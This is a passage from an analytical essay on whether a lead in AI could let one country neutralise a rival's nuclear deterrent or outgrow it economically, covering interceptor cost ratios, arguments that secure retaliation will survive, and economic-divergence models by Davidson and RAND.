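The interceptor's price falls a hundredfold in this example, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but the two sides would spend equally only if every interceptor hit. Pimpale puts the accuracy of current American interceptors at 55 per cent. At that rate, if each shot were independent, the attacker would need four interceptors for a 96 per cent chance of stopping one missile, and would spend four dollars for every dollar the defender spent.

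An attacker much richer than its rival might still overcome this disadvantage. A state that could spend five times as much as its rival could afford a ratio of four to one, and an AI lead might make it that rich. Some other examples would also favor the attacker more than interceptors do. A satellite network that can find 100 launchers may be able to find 200 at little extra cost.

A bigger problem is that the example keeps the lagging state's costs fixed. In Pimpale's longer essay, both the United States and China have AI that can do most programming, and he puts the current American lead at about seven months. Both countries' costs would therefore fall. If the leader's costs fell tenfold and the follower's fivefold, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $200,000, so the leader would still spend five dollars to counter each dollar its rival spent. The leader's costs would have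 to fall much further than its rival's, which probably requires a lead much longer than seven months.

### How far cheap cognitive labour would reduce costs

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, which he uses as a guide to the cost of missiles, satellites and interceptors. He treats their research and development as mostly cognitive labour, and their selling and administration as almost entirely so. Their remaining costs are for building and launching the products, which includes engineers' work as well as welding, assembly, materials and components.

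His percentages match Rocket Lab's *Form 8-K* (2026) for 2024 and Firefly Aerospace's *Form 8-K* (2026) for 2025. The table also includes Rocket Lab's 2025 figures and shows how far total costs would fall if research, selling and administration became free and all other costs stayed the same. Percentages are rounded.

| | Rocket Lab, 2024 | Rocket Lab, 2025 | Firefly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of products and services sold | 51% | 48% | 31% |
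| Research and development | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Selling and administration | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| Fall in total cost | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |

If cognitive labour makes up a share *s* of total cost and becomes free, the total falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). A tenfold fall requires *s* to be 90 per cent. Even if AI also eliminated half the cost of the products and services sold, total costs would fall about fourfold at Rocket Lab and 6.5-fold at Firefly.

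The table is too favourable to Pimpale's argument, because research also uses up hardware. Firefly Aerospace's 2025 operating expenses, which exclude the cost of sales, included $122 million for pay, $16 million for contractors and outside services, $77 million for materials and consumables, and $21 million for depreciation and amortisation. Research and development cost $200 million. Pay accounted for less than 61 per cent of that, because the $122 million also covers people in sales and administration. If AI replaced all those employees and contractors, Firefly's total costs would fall by about a third, or by about half if AI also halved the cost of sales.

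Pimpale's best reply is that the cost of components also includes cognitive labour. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, which the maker must recover from few sales. If AI made every supplier's research cheap, the materials in Firefly's accounts would become cheaper too.

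But the star tracker is also expensive because its maker sells so few. A programme that bought tens of thousands of interceptors would spread their design cost over all of them, with or without AI. Research would then be a small part of each interceptor's price, so automating it would save little. Research is an unusually large part of the launch companies' costs because both are still developing new rockets. Firefly spent more on research in 2025 than it received in revenue.

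Pimpale also cites a study by Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. This ranking does not show what share of aerospace costs AI could eliminate. Pimpale may be right that military products would become cheaper still, since their makers spend heavily on compliance and security clearances, but the two companies' accounts do not list those costs separately.

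The accounts therefore support a fall in cost of perhaps two- or threefold. A threefold fall would reduce the $10 million interceptor to about $3.3 million, still more than three times the price of the missile. For a tenfold fall, factories, test sites, launches and materials would also have to become much cheaper. That probably requires advanced robotics, which Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on.

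### Three versions of the claim

The claim that AI could disarm a nuclear power has at least three versions. AI might find the weapons by analysing data that states already collect, it might make known systems cheap enough to build in enormous numbers, or it might invent something that nobody can now describe. Evidence for one version is little help in judging the others.

**Better analysis of existing data** would need the least new equipment and could arrive soonest, since a state could install it as software. Participants in the RAND workshops argued mostly about this possibility. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, treats it as an open question whether AI could infer secrets from information that nobody protects. AI cannot locate a submarine from data that contain no trace of it, and Geist and Lohn note that the lack of data might defeat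 even advanced AI.

Governments could now test whether AI can find a rival's submarines. A navy knows where its own submarines have been, so it could give an AI system the data that a rival might have collected and count how many submarines the system finds. It would also have to count false alarms and repeat the test with decoys. If the system did well, that would be strong evidence that AI can find submarines, but the navy would almost certainly keep the result secret.

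**Cheaper mass production** is Pimpale's version of the argument, and outsiders can check it more easily because prices should fall. Rocket Lab reports an $816 million contract to design and build 18 satellites for missile warning, tracking and defence, or about $45 million each. If Pimpale's forecast is right, a similar order in the mid-2030s should cost about $4.5 million per satellite in the country with the AI lead. A rival could also see the factories and launches, and would have some time to respond.

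**Inventions nobody can now specify** are the hardest to assess, because engineers cannot estimate their cost or look for countermeasures. Aschenbrenner's idea of remotely deactivating nuclear weapons is one example. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes "wonder weapons" among the reasons to expect a decisive strategic advantage. The reasoning is that once one side automates AI research, a small lead could grow quickly and produce weapons that its rivals cannot match.

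The best available evidence is indirect and concerns how much AI speeds up science. In a thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, while the US Navy was still putting its new missile submarines into service. They acknowledge that very few measurements of AI's effect on science exist. Pimpale's longer essay gives a reason to expect a smaller speedup, which is that research can go no faster than people can run the experiments, however capable AI becomes. A laboratory that spent half its time on experiments could therefore at most double its pace.

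Faster science might also help the side that is hiding its weapons. Aschenbrenner himself expects new weapons and new defences to upend deterrence repeatedly. If the country leading in AI discovered a way to find its rival's submarines, it would have to use it before the rival discovered a new way to hide them, and be confident that the rival had not already done so.

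## The view that secure retaliation will survive AI

An attacker that cannot rule out a hidden countermeasure has a good reason not to strike, and some analysts expect that doubt to persist however much AI advances. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, make the fullest case in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). They accept that AI could make it easier to find launchers and submarines, tell warheads from decoys and break into command networks, but they doubt that these improvements would together make a disarming strike possible.

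### The attacker has to get everything right

A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos at almost the same moment. The defender needs only some of its weapons to survive, and the attacker will be deterred if it thinks they might.

Small chances of failure add up quickly when an attacker must destroy every weapon. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of China's six missile submarines and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of its roughly 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If every outcome were independent, the attacker would have a 74 per cent chance of destroying all the submarines and a 27 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers. Its chance of doing both would be 20 per cent, before counting any silos.

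In reality the outcomes would be linked. A method that found one submarine would probably find the others, so the chance of complete success could be well above 20 per cent. But if China had learned to defeat the method, the attacker might miss the whole fleet.

The attacker would struggle to find out which of these to expect. A navy can test a tracking system on its own submarines, but the test will not show what a rival would do to hide in a crisis. Similarly, Winter-Levy argued in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an attacker cannot try out malware on a rival's nuclear command network, because the attempt might look like the start of a first strike.

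Defensive countermeasures are often inexpensive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest decoys, faster launchers and nets over roads, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. A state that is losing the AI race could therefore still protect its weapons.

An attacker with good missile defences would not need to destroy quite every weapon, as Pimpale points out. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that the defender can overwhelm the attacker's interceptors with decoys, or smuggle in a weapon to bypass them.

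Even a technically perfect system would need a leader willing to trust it. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe them and order a huge nuclear attack on that basis. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack. That precedent is imperfect, since those leaders had no Soviet nuclear arsenal to fear. According to Lieber and Press, once the Soviet Union had one, US leaders planned to strike first if it seemed about to attack.

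### AI as a tool of deception

Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 report on AI and nuclear war, thinks that AI can help a state hide its weapons as well as help its rival find them. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he calls the tools for hiding them "fog-of-war machines". Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains that these are systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and tricks that fool radar. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Geist's view with Hendrycks and his co-authors' expectation that superintelligence could overturn deterrence. If Geist is right, AI could make retaliatory forces harder to find and so help keep them safe.

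Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why deception can defeat even a perfect analyst. Suppose a country has ten decoys for every real launcher, so that any given vehicle has a one-in-eleven chance of being real. A sensor picks up a certain heat pattern from 90 per cent of real launchers and 9 per cent of decoys. A launcher is ten times as likely as a decoy to show the pattern, so a vehicle that shows it has an even chance of being real. But if the defender improves the decoys until 90 per cent of them show the pattern too, the chance falls back to one in eleven. The sensor still works, but its reading no longer helps to distinguish launchers from decoys, however intelligent the analyst is.

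The argument depends on decoys staying cheap. According to a New Scientist review of his book, Geist thinks they are cheap, and that is probably true of a decoy that only has to fool a camera. But if the searcher also measures heat, radio signals and how a vehicle moves, the defender has to fake all of them at once, which costs more. The defender could instead disguise its real launchers as ordinary lorries, and the searcher would then have to examine all the traffic in the country.

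A bigger difficulty is that one side may have much better AI. Even if AI helps deception as much as detection, the leader might see through the follower's fakes. It could also use deception to hide its preparations for an attack or feed false information to the follower's warning systems. Geist's argument is therefore more convincing for rivals with similar AI than when one has the kind of lead Aschenbrenner imagines. In that case, the follower's best protection would be to hide its weapons in ways that don't depend on fooling the leader's AI.

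### Whether the search is too hard to compute

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Geist also argues that some of the problems an attacker must solve may be computationally intractable, even for a superintelligence. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far.

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could finish. They are usually describing the worst case, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every example quickly, though many examples may still be easy.

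Tracking launchers illustrates the difference. Suppose a satellite photographs 130 identical launchers twice, half an hour apart. An analyst trying to work out which launcher went where could match the two sets in about 10^220 ways. Yet an ordinary computer can find the best match almost instantly, because the structure of the problem lets it avoid checking every possible match. With three or more sets of photographs, the general problem becomes intractable in the worst case.

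But the problem is easier in a real country than in the worst case. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be at most 30 kilometres away after half an hour, and it needs roads that can bear its weight, so almost all of those matches are impossible. An approximate method could get most of the rest right. Some mistakes would not matter, because an attacker that knows where all the launchers are does not need to know which is which. Similarly, finding the best strike schedule for hundreds of warheads may be intractable, but the attacker only needs a schedule that works.

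Worst-case intractability therefore does not show that a search of Russia or China would fail, but it does mean that an approximate search may offer no guarantee of having found every target. That is a serious problem for an attacker attempting a splendid first strike and a much smaller one for an attacker that only wants to limit damage.

The defender can also make its missiles harder to track. If several vehicles enter a tunnel and come out looking the same, the analyst loses track of which one carries the missile. If a crew chooses one of 20 tunnels at random and leaves no trace, no AI can do better than a one-in-twenty guess. This limit comes from missing information, so more computing power does not help. Karadeniz similarly describes Geist's argument as resting on the problem of reasoning under uncertainty, and the argument is stronger in that form than as a claim about computation.

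An attacker that cannot tell which of the 20 tunnels holds the launcher can still attack all of them. Uncertainty protects the defender only if it creates more possible targets than the attacker can afford to hit, so the outcome again depends on how AI affects the cost of weapons.

### How deterrence could hold and still become more dangerous

None of these writers claims that secure retaliation would guarantee safety. According to the abstract of Geist's book, AI could have a huge impact on deterrence and stability even if it does not make retaliatory forces vulnerable.

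Winter-Levy and Lalwani write that a government might build more warheads, put more of them on mobile launchers and order the launchers to drive faster if it feared that AI was making its weapons easier to find or its command systems easier to attack. It might also let crews fire without orders from the capital, which would leave a rival fewer radio messages to intercept, and remove steps from the procedure for retaliating. These measures make a disarming strike harder. But fast-moving launchers have more accidents, crews that don't need orders can fire by mistake, and a shorter procedure leaves fewer chances to catch a false alarm. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about states with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

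The Soviet Union faced the same trade-off. By most accounts, its Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. That made killing the leadership less useful to an attacker, but a false detection during a communications failure could have given those commanders launch authority when there was no attack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement and reported a malfunction.

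In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, expects a state's decision to put AI into systems like these to depend largely on how confident it is that it can retaliate. A confident state has little reason to accept an unreliable system because it is fast, but a state that fears losing its weapons in minutes may decide that the speed is worth the risk.

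The risk is considerable because developers don't have a large set of real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on. They have to use simulated ones, and the system may fail in unfamiliar situations. People may also trust it too much. Horowitz cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They overlooked events that the aid missed, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

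Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest early on, when users overestimate a new technology. After some failures they may trust it too little, and with experience their expectations should come to match its performance. He also thinks AI could help by recognising a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to decide whether the warning was real. Armed forces also want weapons that work and that they control, so they have good reasons to be cautious.

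Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet to test any of this. He predicts that North Korea and Pakistan will find automation more tempting than the United States does. He also points to Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers, but Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so its interest fits better with his explanation that conventional weakness makes it rely more on nuclear weapons.

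Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision would not remove these risks. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide, but that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines could make people more likely to choose war. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls human control necessary but not enough, and notes that nuclear states have not agreed on what it means. An officer who has two minutes to act on an AI system's warning is formally in control, but has much less chance to question the warning than Petrov did.

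*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that sensors, AI and precise conventional missiles may together threaten mobile nuclear forces without the attacker using nuclear weapons first. A state that lost launchers this way during a conventional war might still have enough left to retaliate, but it would have to decide whether to use the remaining launchers before it lost more.

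In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, expects the next 15 years to become more dangerous whatever policies governments adopt. He is less confident than Winter-Levy and Lalwani that weapons can stay hidden. He thinks that AI, combined with drones, sensors in space and hacked phones, can already track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He illustrates this with an app that lets an insurance company follow its customers' driving. The comparison is weak, because customers install the app in return for a discount, while a missile crew can leave its phones behind. But Bracken also says that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a way to counter it. If he is right on both points, nuclear states will repeatedly fear that their forces are exposed, and each scare could push them towards riskier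 ways of protecting themselves.

### What its defenders concede

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument depends on rivals having time to respond. Both told 80,000 Hours that the argument would be weaker if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. They advise governments to watch for rapid increases in rivals' AI capabilities, which could follow if AI research were fully automated. Winter-Levy still expects armed forces to need much longer than weeks or months to test a new capability and learn to use it, though he says nobody can know how long. But this would delay the defender as well as the attacker, so it does not guarantee that the defender will adapt first.

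Winter-Levy also concedes that better analysis of intelligence a state already collects might go unnoticed, unlike new sensors or interceptors, in which case a rival would not know that it needed new countermeasures.

Horowitz also accepts that the danger to retaliatory forces would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improved faster than most experts assume. Experts have not predicted AI progress well. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher expected AI to be about 45 years away from doing mathematical research on its own, but by 2026 AI systems were already proving new theorems.

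The case for continuity is also limited mainly to whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Winter-Levy treats the value of merely reducing the damage from retaliation as an open dispute. He says that how much damage a country would accept is a political question, so better technology cannot settle it. He also allows that AI might create forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons altogether, though he doubts they would force a nuclear state to give way on anything it cared about enough.

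## The view that a lead can pay off with arsenals intact

A country that leads in AI could benefit from its lead without making a nuclear-armed rival give way or finding the rival's missile submarines. It could grow until the rival's economy hardly matters, or win conflicts that the rival doesn't care about enough to risk nuclear war.

### How a larger economy could pull away

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. People usually imagine that advantage as a military position. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

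Large economies now grow roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two of them grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson argues that AI able to do all cognitive and physical work would end this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more labour. That labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much, and the rest of the argument assumes they are wrong.

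His equation for output after *t* years is Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is initial output and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

If the leader starts with an output of 60, the follower with 40, and k is 0.001, then at first the leader grows at 6 per cent a year and the follower at 4 per cent.

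| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower's output nearly triples, and it reaches each level of output about eight years and four months after the leader. This delay stays constant, but the leader eventually grows so fast that the gap in output becomes enormous.

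The equation gives the leader infinite output shortly before year 17, so it must stop applying before then. How far the leader pulls ahead depends on how fast an economy can ultimately grow. If growth in this example could never exceed 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, the leader's share would settle at about 70 per cent. If the limit were 30 per cent, the share would settle at about 92 per cent. For the share to pass 99 per cent, an economy would have to be able to double about every 15 months. Davidson thinks labour and infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

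### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

The example treats each country as if it grew alone, but a small country can share in its trading partners' growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, a bloc of all the other countries would start three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

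He thinks an AI lead could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The estimate makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, since the American share is already a quarter and cannot itself rise that much. A bloc would need a smaller rise, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

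But no country makes everything that a modern economy needs. If trade stopped, the United States would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

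This reply assumes that a break would hurt everyone equally, but the other countries might lose less because they could keep trading with one another. In the example, if the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 and everyone else's only from 40 to 25, the leader would become the smaller economy. Under Davidson's equation, a threefold fall in output would delay the leader's explosive growth by about 33 years if it came at the start, but by only 16 months if it came in year 16. The leader would therefore lose least by cutting off trade late, after other countries had had years to copy its technology.

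Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made it much easier for other companies to build similar systems. AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI that taught German workers to build robots in German factories, and many of the robots would then be in Germany.

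To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made Americans richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies, acting as a bloc, extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The United States is not clearly pursuing this. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could divide the world's economies as the industrial revolution did, but it also describes the aim of "establishing global dominance through technology exports", which would help other countries learn from American products.

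Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replies that copying happens at human speed. If AI made one country's research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart its products and work out how to make them. In six months, the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in 50 years, so the copies would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rare, because few people would know the secrets once AI did the research.

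Davidson answers that AI would speed up copying as well, and that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with the finished product. If the follower has only human engineers, Kokotajlo is probably right. If the leader's companies sell it good AI, or its own AI is only slightly behind, it could copy much faster. The two also disagree about how soon factories and robots would multiply after AI research took off. If that took many years, followers could acquire similar AI and catch up while the physical economy was still growing.

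Even a huge lead might be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover while others were still catching up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

### RAND's model of a lead that widens itself

Davidson's equation has no term for copying. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models copying and compounding growth together. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

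Sytsma tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much computing hardware they have. When investment responds slowly, he also tracks a gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use. Copying, saturated markets and hardware shortages work against the leader.

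With plenty of hardware, and once the initial head start has faded, the core of the model is two equations:

- yearly change in the quality gap = a × quality gap + b × usage gap
- yearly change in the usage gap = c × quality gap + d × usage gap

Copying makes a and d negative, because it closes both gaps. The feedback between quality and use makes b and c positive. The lead then fades when a × d is greater than b × c, and grows when it is smaller. Suppose each gap would close at 20 per cent a year on its own, so that a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower is copying as fast as before.

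The quality gap can also widen itself, because better AI may be better at AI research. This is what people usually mean by an *intelligence explosion*. In the model, it makes the parameter *a* positive, so the lead grows no matter how strong the other feedback is.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different parameters and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The income gap between leader and follower closed in about 21 per cent of them. In another 28 per cent it was set to keep growing, but after 20 years the leader's income was still only about 30 per cent higher on average. In the remaining 51 per cent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start had little effect on how often the lead grew, but it made the lead grow further. With fast investment, the share of simulations reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head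 start to 62 per cent with a two-year one.

The 51 per cent depends mostly on whether an intelligence explosion happens, which the model takes as an input, so it is not an estimate of how likely this outcome is. Sytsma drew the parameter for AI's effect on its own progress evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so AI sped up its own progress in about five-eighths of the simulations, or roughly 2,500. Of these, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82, or about 5 per cent, of the other 1,500 or so. The top of the range is partly a guess, because Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

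Of the 82 hundredfold gaps that opened without an intelligence explosion, 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware and two from the feedback between quality and use alone. These gaps also took longer to open. In a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of 14.5 years, compared with about 10 years with an intelligence explosion.

He then took the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the gap was fivefold. One response, *denial*, slows the leader's AI progress and restricts its hardware. The other, *containment*, limits how widely the leader can sell and use its AI abroad. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years.

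| Response at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial worked in about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion cases if the follower began much earlier. Sytsma concludes that acting early can matter more than acting forcefully. The figures in the right-hand column cover only about 80 simulations, though. A follower may also be unable to carry out denial at all, because denial involves controlling the supply of advanced chips and other equipment. The United States can do this to China because it and its allies dominate parts of that supply, but a country whose income was a fifth of its rival's would probably have much less leverage and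 might have to turn to sabotage instead.

The model also assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour, so a shortage of workers never limits the leader. Davidson assumes nearly the opposite, expecting technology to spread because American AI would need foreign workers and factories. Sytsma works out a version in which people remain useful, so adding more AI brings diminishing returns. That version still allows a decisive economic advantage, but its size and timing change. The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods, and it assumes that the rate of copying does not rise as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, the lead could become very large but stable instead of growing without limit.

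### Why nuclear threats are weak over limited stakes

Sytsma takes no position on whether a decisive economic advantage would give the leader military power. The political scientist James Fearon argues that such an advantage would not help the leader conquer a nuclear state. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large economy or strong allies to resist invasion. With a survivable arsenal, even a country as poor as North Korea can resist invasion without either.

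Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that a country that lost the AI race could still defend its homeland but would lose "the power to police the globe". They point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, so an American nuclear threat would not have been believable. They also doubt that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Such conflicts stay conventional, and Goldstein and Salib expect the side with better non-nuclear forces to win most of them.

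Brodie's reasoning about risk explains why nuclear threats over minor stakes are weak. If a disputed reef is worth a ten-thousandth of what a nuclear war would destroy, a state should accept at most a 0.01 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep it. No rival would believe a threat to run a 5 per cent risk. If the state's homeland were invaded, a threat to run very large risks would be believable, because the invasion would endanger almost everything the state valued.

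Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of war. But when the dispute is over something as minor as a reef, neither side wants to bid. Suppose both sides value the reef equally, and even the smallest useful nuclear threat carries a 1 per cent risk of war, an expected loss a hundred times the reef's value. If the leader's AI-equipped forces take the reef in an afternoon, the follower will give it up rather than make a nuclear threat. If the follower had the better conventional forces, it would keep the reef, because the leader would not make a nuclear threat either. Conventional superiority therefore decides who holds the reef, even though neither nuclear arsenal has changed.

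Sechser and Fuhrmann consider nuclear weapons poor tools for seizing things, but AI-equipped conventional forces might be good at it.

Fearon agrees that the first countries to use AI well on the battlefield may be able to seize or defend marginal territory. He compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and considers it nothing very new in military history. He also expects AI to favour defenders once several countries have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and more accurate weapons can find and hit them. Cyberattacks might also make governments more cautious, since a commander who suspects the enemy has broken into his systems will be less confident of carrying out a complex operation.

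A large lead might overcome some of these obstacles. Fearon himself allows that a country able to disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own could have a great advantage, at least for a time. But better forces do not guarantee victory in distant wars. The United States lost in Vietnam despite having far better equipment, partly because its opponents cared more about the outcome.

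### What this would mean for allies

An American ally without nuclear weapons would have more to fear from a Chinese lead than the United States would. The United States could still deter an attack on its own cities, but to protect the ally it would have to either win a conventional war against better-equipped forces or risk those cities, as it did over West Berlin. The same would apply to China's and Russia's partners if the United States led.

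Taiwan shows how hard it can be to tell limited stakes from vital ones. Fearon thinks China could use AI-guided weapons to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack, which would make it harder for the United States to defend Taiwan without nuclear weapons. But he also lists Taiwan with Berlin and Cuba as disputes that states might care about enough to run a real risk of nuclear war. A leading state that mistook a vital interest for a limited one could start a nuclear crisis while expecting an easy conventional victory.

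As the lagging power's protection became less reliable, its allies could build their own nuclear weapons, spend more on defence, or move closer to the leader. The leader could encourage them to move closer by offering access to its AI, and those that did would add their output to its trading bloc. The leader's economic and conventional military advantages could therefore reinforce each other.

But countries might hesitate to join such a bloc. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc form at all. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

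### Whether economic irrelevance would become a nuclear matter

A state that expected to become permanently irrelevant might not see its loss as limited. Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States or China might fear economic, technological and military subjugation if the other were about to develop superintelligence. He adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

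According to IAPS, the argument that such fears would restrain the United States depends on three claims: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China acts to prevent this, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. China could accept the first claim and still not act, because acting might not work.

Brodie's calculation can include that doubt. Suppose a state considers permanent irrelevance half as bad as a nuclear war. If it were certain that a threat would stop the leading state, it could rationally accept up to a 50 per cent chance of war. If it thought the threat had a one-in-ten chance of working, it should accept at most a 5 per cent chance.

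Such a threat would probably have a low chance of working. It would have to make the leader give up something extremely valuable, and the follower would have to check that the leader had stopped. There might also be no obvious moment to make it. In the earlier example, the leader has only 69 per cent of output in year 10, and the follower is two-thirds richer than it was at the start. By year 16, the leader's economy is more than 13 times as large. A government would find it hard to persuade its people to risk nuclear war during the most prosperous decade in their history.

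In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also consider preventive war much less likely than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. Fearon gives a further reason for restraint. A poorer state with a secure arsenal can still prevent invasion, and it can answer coercion over its most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. The Soviet Union lost its economic contest with the West without going to war over it.

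This reassurance depends on the follower believing that its arsenal will stay secure as the gap grows. Pimpale's argument about the cost-exchange ratio gives the follower reason to doubt that, because a leader a hundred times as rich could easily afford enough interceptors even if the ratio did not improve. The leader would still have to make the interceptors work, and the follower could look for ways around them, but their cost would no longer protect the follower. A government that foresaw this would have reason to resist falling behind economically, to protect its nuclear deterrent. Its best chance to act would come early, when it had the least evidence that the gap would keep growing.

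## Whether AI can find missile submarines

Missile submarines would probably be the hardest part of an arsenal for a richer rival to destroy, because the rival would first have to find them. A submarine has little protection once an enemy knows where it is. Pimpale thinks satellites and underwater drones could expose submarines if AI made both cheap and capable enough. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. He has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, and his paper is the most detailed public account of what each sensor can do.

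### Why the sea hides them

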